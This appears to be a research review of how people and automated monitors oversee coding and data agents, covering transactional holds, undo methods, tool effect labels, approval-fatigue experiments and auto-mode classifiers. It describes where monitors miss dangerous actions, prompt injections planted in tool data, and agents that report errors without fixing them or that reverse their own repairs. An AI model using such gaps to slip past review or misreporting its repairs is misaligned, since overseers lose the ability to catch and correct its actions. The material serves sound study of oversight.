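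Keeping changes private can save time. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system that predicts a coding agent's next tool calls and runs them early in private copies. The system publishes a result only if the agent then makes that call and the files the call used haven't changed. Coding work went 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast, and an audit of 4,010 checks found no wrongly accepted results. The system blocks network messages from the early runs and never predicts file edits, because an edit depends on what the agent has just read. No person approves anything in this design, but the same method could help an agent that works ahead of its reviewer.

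Stricter checks can also send reviewers more requests. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares two ways of controlling 43 scripted actions. One checked each action at a single point in time, and the other tied permission to conditions that had to remain true. The second reduced harmful outside effects from 15 to one but raised requests to a person from five to 14.

Better labels don't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs to count how often two rules would have required approval. A rule that required approval before writes would have stopped the agent 1,895 times. A rule based on how hard each effect was to reverse, which also covered data leaving the system, would have stopped it 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

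The second rule did better on attacks, in which someone had planted harmful instructions for the agent to read. It would have flagged for approval all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify in the records, while the simple rule would have flagged 18. The second rule would have flagged the other 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. The replay continued after each hypothetical approval request, so it can't show how an agent or a reviewer would have reacted.

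### Committing one piece of analysis at a time

Sun and colleagues use transactions for a different purpose in *Agentic Transaction*, published in August 2026. Their agent analyses collections of data files, and the main danger is that a mistake in one step spoils the later ones. It works in short cycles:

1. It explores the data with code that only reads.
2. It writes and runs the next piece of analysis.
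3. A program checks the result. If the result passes, the agent adds it to its workspace and memory. If not, the agent discards the attempt and tries again, up to twice, using the feedback from the check.

The check looks for errors, asks a language model to criticise the work, and tests whether the agent's code follows from what it found. For this test, a small model calculates how likely the agent's text is with and without the evidence. If the text $y$ consists of $n$ tokens (word fragments), the model's confidence in it, given the context $c$, is

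$$\text{conf}(y \mid c) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid c, y_{<i})\right).$$

If the evidence hardly changes the confidence in the important parts of the code, the agent may have ignored the evidence, so it tries again. This check could catch an agent that merges two accounts without using the dates of birth it has just read, but not one that never looked up the dates or that relied on a wrong date in the database.

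On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 64.0% when both used the same Qwen model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%. Because of the cycles, the agent took 22.8 coding steps per task with Qwen instead of 9.4, and the cost rose from $0.08 to $0.10. With GLM-5.2, the cost rose from $0.12 to $0.61 for a gain of 3.2 percentage points.

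On the environmental tasks, the full agent, which discards failed attempts, scored 90.0%, while a version that kept them in its workspace and memory scored 78.3%. Taking the majority answer from three Claude Code runs gave 75.2% and used more than twice as many tokens, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result.

When a person rejects an agent's work, it may likewise help to remove that work from the agent's memory as well as from the data, while keeping the reason for the rejection. Sun and colleagues didn't test this with people. Their tasks also had no outside effects to hold back, so the scores support using the cycles to improve analysis but aren't evidence about whether they prevent unwanted emails or payments.

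### When the label is wrong

Atomix holds an email only if its adapter correctly labels the call as irreversible. Besides the wrong effect class in the email test, Mohammadi and colleagues introduced several other labelling errors and ran 200 trials for each.

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| It lists more data than the call affects | No failures, though agents may wait unnecessarily |
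| It lists too little data | 66 violations of the data's rules |
| It gives an irreversible effect the wrong class | 17 unwanted effects |
| It has no compensating action | 35 unwanted effects, with an alert |

The wrong class caused far fewer leaks here than in the email test, where the total was 300 out of 500. The rate depends on how the test makes transactions abort, so neither figure predicts the rate in a company. Both tests show that a system can follow its commit procedure correctly and still let an unwanted effect through.

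*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) compared Atomix, Cordon and four other designs, and found that all six depend on information that each design's developers attach to tools, such as idempotency keys, effect classes and compensating actions. The standard hints in the Model Context Protocol don't replace this information. A hint can mark repeated calls as safe, but it can't supply an idempotency key or specify how to undo a call.

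Many tools lack even these hints. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public servers and found that 26.0% had none. Only 12.9% had a usable label for whether a tool that makes changes is destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint for them. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rose to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a smaller random sample had no hints, and that each server labelled either all of its tools or none.

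Asking for approval whenever a tool has no safety label doesn't catch destructive tools that are falsely labelled safe. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications that run agents. They calculated that if every application asked before using any tool not labelled as safe, the destructive tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of the pairs, because its developer had labelled it read-only or non-destructive. The rule would also produce many unnecessary requests. For harmless tools that the researchers' search had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to respond to an approval request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

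Some labels are wrong because a tool's effect depends on how the agent uses it. When Waghmare and Sufi reviewed their labels with an AI system's help, the system recommended treating a browser search tool as read-only. It had missed an option that saves the results to a file. A database query that starts with "SELECT", the usual command for reading data, may also call a function that changes data. So the adapter has to check each call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

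Cordon relies less on labels for files because it runs commands on a shadow copy and records what they change. It still needs a description of each tool's external effects. It either rejects calls it can't describe or lets them through and records that they crossed its boundary. A reviewer has a real veto only if Cordon rejects these calls.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system that calculates a tool's risk from the kinds of effect the tool can have, such as changing files or using the network, instead of relying on the tool's own risk label. Developers may label a tool's effects as harder to undo than the calculation suggests, but if they label them as easier to undo, the system won't start. This prevents developers from carelessly understating the risk, although someone still has to classify each kind of effect correctly.

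Correct labels don't help if the agent can bypass the adapters, so Atomix also needs credential confinement. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that Atomix's guarantees depend on developers adopting its whole system of transactions and resources. It proposes a smaller gate that holds calls, removes duplicates and rejects stale calls. The gate doesn't need compensating actions, which makes it easier to add, but calls still have to pass through it.

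A company can also check the result instead of trusting the label. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that compares the lasting changes a task makes with a separately approved outcome. For our job, the approved outcome might be that the spare rows disappear and the store credit moves to the surviving accounts. If a tool labelled read-only deleted another customer's row, the comparison would reveal it. To prevent the deletion, the system would have to run the tool on a private copy and compare the changes with the approved outcome before merging them.

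## Experiments on undoing and repairing agents' work

Atomix and Cordon hold many effects back, so refusing them leaves little to undo. But if a reviewer doesn't look at the 40 merged accounts until the next morning, a refusal has to reverse changes that have already taken effect. Researchers have tested several ways of reversing such changes, including running compensating actions from a log, restoring saved state and asking the agent to repair its own mistake. In all of these tests a fault or a program triggered the undo, so the results show what a late refusal could reverse but provide little evidence of how people would use one.

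### Keeping a record outside the model

Undoing work requires an accurate record of it, and language models can lose track of what they have already done. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) tested four then-current models on planning problems about a wedding and a family dinner. In one, a driver called Pat reaches the airport at 12:40 to collect two friends, and at 1:00 an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had Pat set out for the airport just after 1:00, even though Pat had already made that trip.

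SagaLLM stores the task's data outside the model, along with a log of each operation and the reasoning behind it, and a graph of which operations depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the graph shows which hotel and train bookings depended on it, and the system cancels them. Separate checking agents, which see only a small part of the task, look for broken constraints, such as an oven left unattended. In the paper's travel example, the user approves a revised plan before the agent makes new bookings.

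The evidence for SagaLLM consists of worked cases. Chang and Geng show schedules that the models got wrong and explain how SagaLLM would avoid the errors, but they report no success rates, and the test problems had no real bookings to cancel.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* provides some numbers, although its designers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. The RAC system works with an existing agent without changing the agent's code. It intercepts and logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, and then requests an alternative call from a language model. If that fails too, RAC goes back through the log, runs a compensating action for each completed call, and reports to the agent what it reversed. Developers can specify the compensating tool for each call, but in most of the tests a language model had to find it.

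The hardest tests involved failures that the agent's instructions didn't mention. Two were scheduling problems in which machines broke down, either briefly or permanently. In the third, the agent booked flights for three people, the last booking always failed, and the agent had to cancel the other two. Each method was tried three times on each problem.

| Method | Successes in 9 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes in 9 runs with GPT-5.4 |
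|---|---|---|
| RAC | 8 | 6 |
| SagaLLM, as repaired | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary agent with instructions on recovery | 3 | 6 |
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 3 |

With the stronger model, RAC did no better than an agent that had instructions on how to recover. Every method failed all three GPT-5.4 runs of the flight problem, the one most like a late refusal because it requires undoing several finished steps. Nine runs are too few to rank the methods closely. In one extra run with no limit on computation, SagaLLM's improvised recovery replanned an impossible task ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. With real bookings, each compensation could have cost a fee.

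When RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This avoids raising an error whenever an agent prints a line of text, but RAC would treat our 40 emails the same way, and the rollback could look complete to a reviewer even though all of them had been delivered. RAC also reverses everything in the log, so a reviewer who objected only to merging the father and son would lose the other 39 merges as well, unless each pair had its own log.

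### Keeping a change only if nothing gets worse

A system can also decide for itself when to undo. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe agents that repair failures in cloud services without waiting for a person. STRATUS treats up to 20 commands as one transaction and scores the severity of the service's problems before and after it:

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|.$$

$A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service commitments, such as a promised response time, and $L$ the set of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. STRATUS keeps a change if the score stays the same or falls. If the score rises, an undo agent restores each changed resource, starting with the most recently changed. The system blocks commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume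 instead of deleting it.

A useless change meets the "no worse" standard, because an equal score is good enough. A reduction in one kind of harm can also offset an increase in another. If all the weights are 1, a repair that clears three alerts but disables two machines lowers the score by one, so STRATUS keeps it. A person who approved the weights in advance would be accepting every trade-off those weights allow. The score also covers only what someone has chosen to measure. Merging the father's account with his son's sets off no alert and disables no machine, so a system using a score like this one would keep the merge.

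STRATUS with OpenAI's GPT-4o repaired nine of 13 simulated failures when it undid each failed attempt before trying again. It repaired three when it retried without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. Undoing seems to have helped mainly by giving each new attempt a clean start. If a reviewer refuses an agent's merge, the agent needs the same clean start before it tries again.

In a second collection, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but this result is weaker evidence. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected program cleared the simulated fault, so restarting programs one by one was enough. Chen and colleagues warn that this approach may not work on lasting faults.

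They also prove that severity never rises above its starting level, but the proof assumes that every undo is exact and doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In one of their examples, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents see only the 15 before and after. Customers would still have been affected while severity was at 30, and the undo would not recover orders that failed during that time.

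### When a snapshot is enough

STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time. But in a company's customer database, clerks may have made valid changes since the agent finished, and undoing the agent's work after a refusal should leave those changes in place. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selective undo with agents that change their own set-up, including settings, tools and the order of processing steps. In each of 300 tasks, a valid change followed an earlier one, and the system had to undo only the earlier one.

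| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore a snapshot of only what the earlier change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run an undo program written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

A full snapshot always failed because it erased the later change, as restoring a whole file did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. The limited snapshot did best, and the model-written program never succeeded where the limited snapshot failed. Both did much worse when the two changes fell in the same list or container. For example, if the agent adds a note to account 8812 and a clerk adds another below it, restoring the old list of notes removes both notes.

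A limited snapshot is possible only if the system knows exactly what the change will affect, can save the old state as data, and can write that state back directly. A row in the company's own database meets all three conditions. An open network connection can't be saved as data. For a cancelled subscription, the company can save the old price but can't write it into the payment service's records. Sah and colleagues intended model-written undo for cases where no snapshot will work, but their comparison included no such cases, and they didn't model outside services. The 300 successes therefore support taking snapshots of a company's own data, but they give no reason to expect a clean undo elsewhere.

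A model-written undo program can also work in one situation and fail in another. If an agent changes a timeout setting from 30 to 60 seconds, the undo should restore 30, but if the setting didn't exist before, the undo should delete it. In a separate set of 600 tasks, a language model produced 478 changes that worked, but the undo for 197 of them (41%) failed when researchers tested it from varied starting states. With only basic undo commands, the model repaired none of the 197 after the usual kinds of error feedback. It repaired 180 within four attempts when it had extra commands for ordered lists, files and similar items. Users therefore have little reason to rely on an "undo" button until someone has tested the program it runs from more than one starting state.

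### Asking the agent to put it right

When no ready-made undo exists, a reviewer may just tell the agent to fix its mistake. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well this works on 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. The researchers restored the situation just after each error and had other models continue from there. A complete recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and leaving protected data intact. In customer-service tasks, the agent also had to tell the simulated user about the error.

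| Help given | Errors corrected, all 12 models | Complete recoveries, all 12 models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1 Sol | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| The location of the wrong action | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| An explanation and a repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Of these 129 errors, 57 had a demonstrated fix, 15 were proved impossible to fix, and the other 57 remained unsettled. Even on fixable errors in the two sets of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol attempted, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and GPT-6.1 Sol did far better than the rest, so newer models may narrow the gap. For most models, a refusal that only marks account 23 as wrong would change almost nothing. The reviewer, or a program acting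 for them, has to explain what went wrong and how to reverse it.

An agent's report is a poor guide to whether it has repaired anything. Without a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about the error in 74% of its phone and banking tasks, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, the open model gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of these tasks but corrected it in none. An agent can also finish a task without repairing the error. In a set of tasks with personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment.

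Models sometimes undo repairs. In the runs with a plan, models corrected the error in 168 and later undid the correction in 18 of those. When the test program made the correction, models undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Our agent could likewise merge two accounts again after a reviewer has separated them, because they have the same name and address. The system should store the refusal and block the same merge, because the agent may fail to act on a refusal that it can still read in its history.

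Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 recorded runs step by step to see when a repair stopped being possible. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, it was the mistaken action itself, so a reviewer would have had to refuse before that action. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended. For these, a late refusal could have worked as well as an early one, although nobody in these simulations was using the wrong data in the meantime.

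### When nobody knows whether there is anything to undo

An undo also depends on knowing whether the original call took effect. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, tested a way to act when a call has timed out and this is unclear. Their program keeps a list of every state the outside service might be in. After each action $a_t$ and reply $o_{t+1}$, it updates the list $B_t$ and keeps only the states that would have produced that reply:

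$$B_{t+1} = \{ f(s, a_t) : s \in B_t,\ \mathrm{obs}(s, a_t) = o_{t+1} \},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$. The program then allows an action only if it would add no harm in any state on the list, however unlikely that state is.

Suppose our agent sends a customer a $30 refund and the request times out. Even if a lookup shows no refund, the service may still be processing it, as with a timed-out cancellation. What the agent should do next depends on what the service guarantees.

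| What the payment service offers | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| It still recognises the original idempotency key | Repeat the request with that key |
| A reliable lookup and a maximum processing time | Wait that long, look again, and send a new request only if there is no refund |
| Neither | Continue with work that doesn't depend on the refund, and hand the question to a person |

If a refund request times out, trying to reverse the refund immediately is risky, because the reversal can time out too and leave two unknown outcomes. A reviewer's refusal may also fail to stop a request that the service has accepted but not yet carried out. Some services check permission only when they accept a request, so withdrawing permission afterwards has no effect. A late withdrawal can work only with services that check again just before they act.

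Zhu and colleagues tried this on 37 invented cases. Their planner, which looks several steps ahead, completed 28, and so did three simpler methods that used the same safety check. The planner's advice made a bigger difference to two small language models. Across 58 further trials, the models safely completed 30 with the advice and nine without it. The researchers didn't test advice from the simpler methods, which might have helped just as much. The safety check also relied on a full list of the ways each service could behave, including how long future retries might take, and companies rarely publish such a complete list.

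A handover should list the requests sent, their known effects, what remains uncertain, the unfinished work and the actions still permitted. The tests counted the cost of handing over, but no person took over the cases, so the results don't show whether such a list would help someone decide what to do.

### After other people have acted

These experiments mostly measure an undo's success by the state of the software afterwards. In two partial exceptions, Zhu and colleagues count a duplicate effect as a violation even if a later repair makes the final record correct, and Dokme and colleagues note leftover price differences in an additional set of shop and airline tasks. No test includes a customer who reads a message or makes a decision before the undo.

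An essay by miclchen, *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, gives examples of what this leaves out. An agent might put confidential salary information in a calendar invitation to a job candidate. Cancelling the invitation removes the event, but the candidate may already have read the information. A company can also withdraw a job offer, but doing so greatly damages trust.

Researchers have tested only parts of the problem, even for software alone. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that nobody has studied coordinated rollback across the files, databases and web services that one agent may change. It proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with the agent's changes, so that a program can later find and reverse them all. It also requires that undoing one agent's work leave other agents' work intact.

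People's reactions are harder to trace than agents' changes. Suppose the son logs in after the mistaken merge and sees his father's orders. He tells his father, who is angry about the leak and closes the account at noon. At three o'clock, the reviewer refuses the merge. If the system restores both rows as they were that morning, it reopens the account the father closed. If it checks for later changes first, it stops and leaves the merge in place. The company could use the task's identifier to find the merged rows, but not to learn about the conversation between father and son. The reviewer therefore needs to see who has used the merged account since the merge, and someone has to call the father before restoring anything.

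## How people approve: experiments, usage data and surveys

A reviewer may approve a merge they should have refused, even when the system holds every effect until approval, shows the right facts and runs exactly what was approved. Researchers have studied how often this happens by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones, counting clicks in a working product and asking developers about their habits.

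### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest experiment is Anthropic's, published in August 2026 when the company announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. In auto mode, a language model that classifies actions as safe or dangerous replaces most requests for a person's approval.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Clicking "approve" never ran that command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

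| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Asking people to approve those commands would have made little difference, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed (about 5%).

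The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading after too many requests. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomly chose when each tester would meet the command. If it didn't, those who met it after 50 prompts may have been approving requests quickly from the start.

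Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and the post promotes a change that lets agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic also chose what to compare, though its interest is no reason to doubt the counts. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a clerk would be with the company's customers. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones auto mode blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, but Perplexity also has a commercial interest because it sells agents.

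The independent study by Hossain and colleagues found a similar but less dramatic result. Volunteers with a bare prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Half of their requests were unsafe and they had nothing else to do, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many while trying to finish a job, which is more like ordinary work. It therefore seems safe to conclude that people miss many harmful requests, but not that they miss 86% of them everywhere.

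Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

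Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone can't show whether they read them. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful requests that a reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Their approval rate is

$$A = h(1-c) + (1-h)(1-f).$$

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses all of them and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of requests. So does a reviewer who refuses only 13.6% of the harmful requests and 2.9% of the harmless ones. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. Planted commands are useful because the experimenters know this in advance.

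Users' settings are better evidence that prompts wear people down. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Many users have also approved every Python program in advance, which is almost the same as approving every command.

People may approve some requests because they can't understand the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and prompts with too little information were a factor in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

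*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A system that widens an agent's permissions after 100 approvals in a row may therefore be responding to the user's fatigue rather than their trust in the agent.

### Commands, plans and the unit of approval

The much higher rejection rate for plans, 39%, matters when deciding what a person should approve, because reviewers judge plans differently from commands. They have to work out what a command will do, but they compare a plan with what they want, which they know better than the agent does. A reviewer would find little to object to in "Merge 8813 into 8812", but "Merge all accounts with the same name and address" might remind them that relatives can share both.

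But nobody planted harmful steps in those plans, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show what share of bad plans people catch. The rate also depends on which buttons a tool offers. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", people who want a small change have to click "no". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let people edit a request before approving it or attach comments to a plan.

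*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a tool call. For example, a reviewer might approve a sound rule for finding duplicates, but the agent could then type 8831 instead of 8813. For our job, the reviewer should approve the rule before the agent searches for pairs, and the exact pairs before it acts on them.

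Some experimental evidence supports asking people for decisions partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study with 48 participants, confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Both results concern convenience, so they don't show that people caught more harmful actions.

### What developers report about their habits

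Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, yet 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. By kind of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

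Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that developers can return to code later, because it stays in a file. Before approving an action, they have to predict its effects in the middle of other work, and those effects may never appear in the code.

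Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The rest may never look at an action again after approving it, even if they approved it hastily.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how closely they reviewed requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less closely.

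Developers who read diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without close review. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may tend both to read diffs and to review actions closely.

These answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action without a close look can be sensible. The answers still fit the gap between commands and plans. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

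Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on a standard scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic avoided this difficulty by planting clearly dangerous commands. For borderline actions, such as giving a customer a larger refund than usual, a company would first have to decide what counts as a mistake.

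### Finding errors in finished work

Other experiments asked people to judge work an agent had already completed. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and a person can watch the agent, correct it and approve important actions.

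In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each type of summary, so the ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

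For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are inferred from the published averages.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
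| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People worked faster with the new display and felt more confident, but they didn't recognise more errors. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy. The checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. In our job, a tick beside "same customer" would likewise present the agent's opinion as a test result.

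Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a different display. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed finished tasks. In half of the sessions they had only the usual chat record, and in the other half they could also open a diagram showing the agent's steps and each step's inputs and outputs. They judged the task correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat record alone (30%) and in 15 of 23 with the diagram available (65%).

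The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. In one task, the instructions mixed up which news articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. One of six people noticed this from the chat record, and five of six with the diagram. The diagram helped much less with errors in content. An agent screening job applicants had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe, which two of six people noticed without the diagram and three of six with it. For our job, such a diagram could show that the agent never looked up the dates of birth, but not that a date in the database is wrong.

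Accuracy also depended on how people used the information. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the result against the original request, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the final result.

Every run in this study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted every run would have had a perfect score. The diagram may have made people more accurate or only more suspicious. Participants also reviewed the work after the agent had written to the spreadsheets, too late for a refusal to prevent the changes.

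### When a model does the reviewing

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode, in which file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. An automated classifier checks most other actions, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the tools' results, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

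The classifier makes a quick first pass that flags anything doubtful, then a slower second pass that reasons about the flagged items.

| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The sample had only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for the two passes together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the shared history.

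The same design would miss the merge of the father's and son's accounts in our example. The agent reads their two dates of birth in a tool's result, which the classifier never receives. The classifier would receive a request to merge duplicates and a call that merges two accounts, so it would have no reason to flag the call.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits bypassed the check. Auto mode did better against planted instructions in a test that Anthropic commissioned, where none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models. That result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks.

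When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If auto mode's classifier allows an action, no person sees it before it runs, so auto mode isn't an approval point for that action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

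Automatic review can also follow data instead of judging each call separately. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which others. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, one agent carried out 5.0% of unsafe effects, down from 43.3%.

An automated reviewer can help to find where review is worth the time. Ordinary records are misleading on this point, because people tend to review the riskiest actions, so reviewed actions may go wrong more often even when review helps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoided this by tossing a coin, in effect, before each proposed tool call. Half of the calls ran directly. The other half went to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. For each type of call $G$, the effect of review is then

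$$\tau_G = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{review}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{no review}],$$

where $Y$ is the final result of the task and later calls still get their own coin toss.

The effect of review varied with the tool and the agent. In an online shop, review helped a small agent, GPT-5 nano, when it cancelled orders or changed items, but the result for payment changes was unclear. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing all calls that read data had an average effect close to zero, though reviewing those that fetched a customer's account details helped. In simulated phone tasks, checking how GPT-5 nano constructed a date and time raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). The researchers compared 49 groups of calls in these tasks, so about one could look helpful by chance.

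These gains come partly from a stronger model correcting a weaker one, so they don't measure the value of a person's veto. But a company could use the same method with human reviewers, limited to tool calls that would do little harm if unchecked. It might find that human review improves refunds but makes no difference to address changes.

### Would better previews and fewer decisions restore attention?

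One reply to these findings is that people approve carelessly because systems ask too often and show too little. The evidence is stronger for showing too little as a cause than for asking too often.

Hossain and colleagues provide the clearest support for better previews, because they counted wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. Compared with a bare prompt, the display that stated the combined effect more than halved unsafe approvals, mostly by adding facts, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 8% to 14%. People became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, as well as somewhat more suspicious. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

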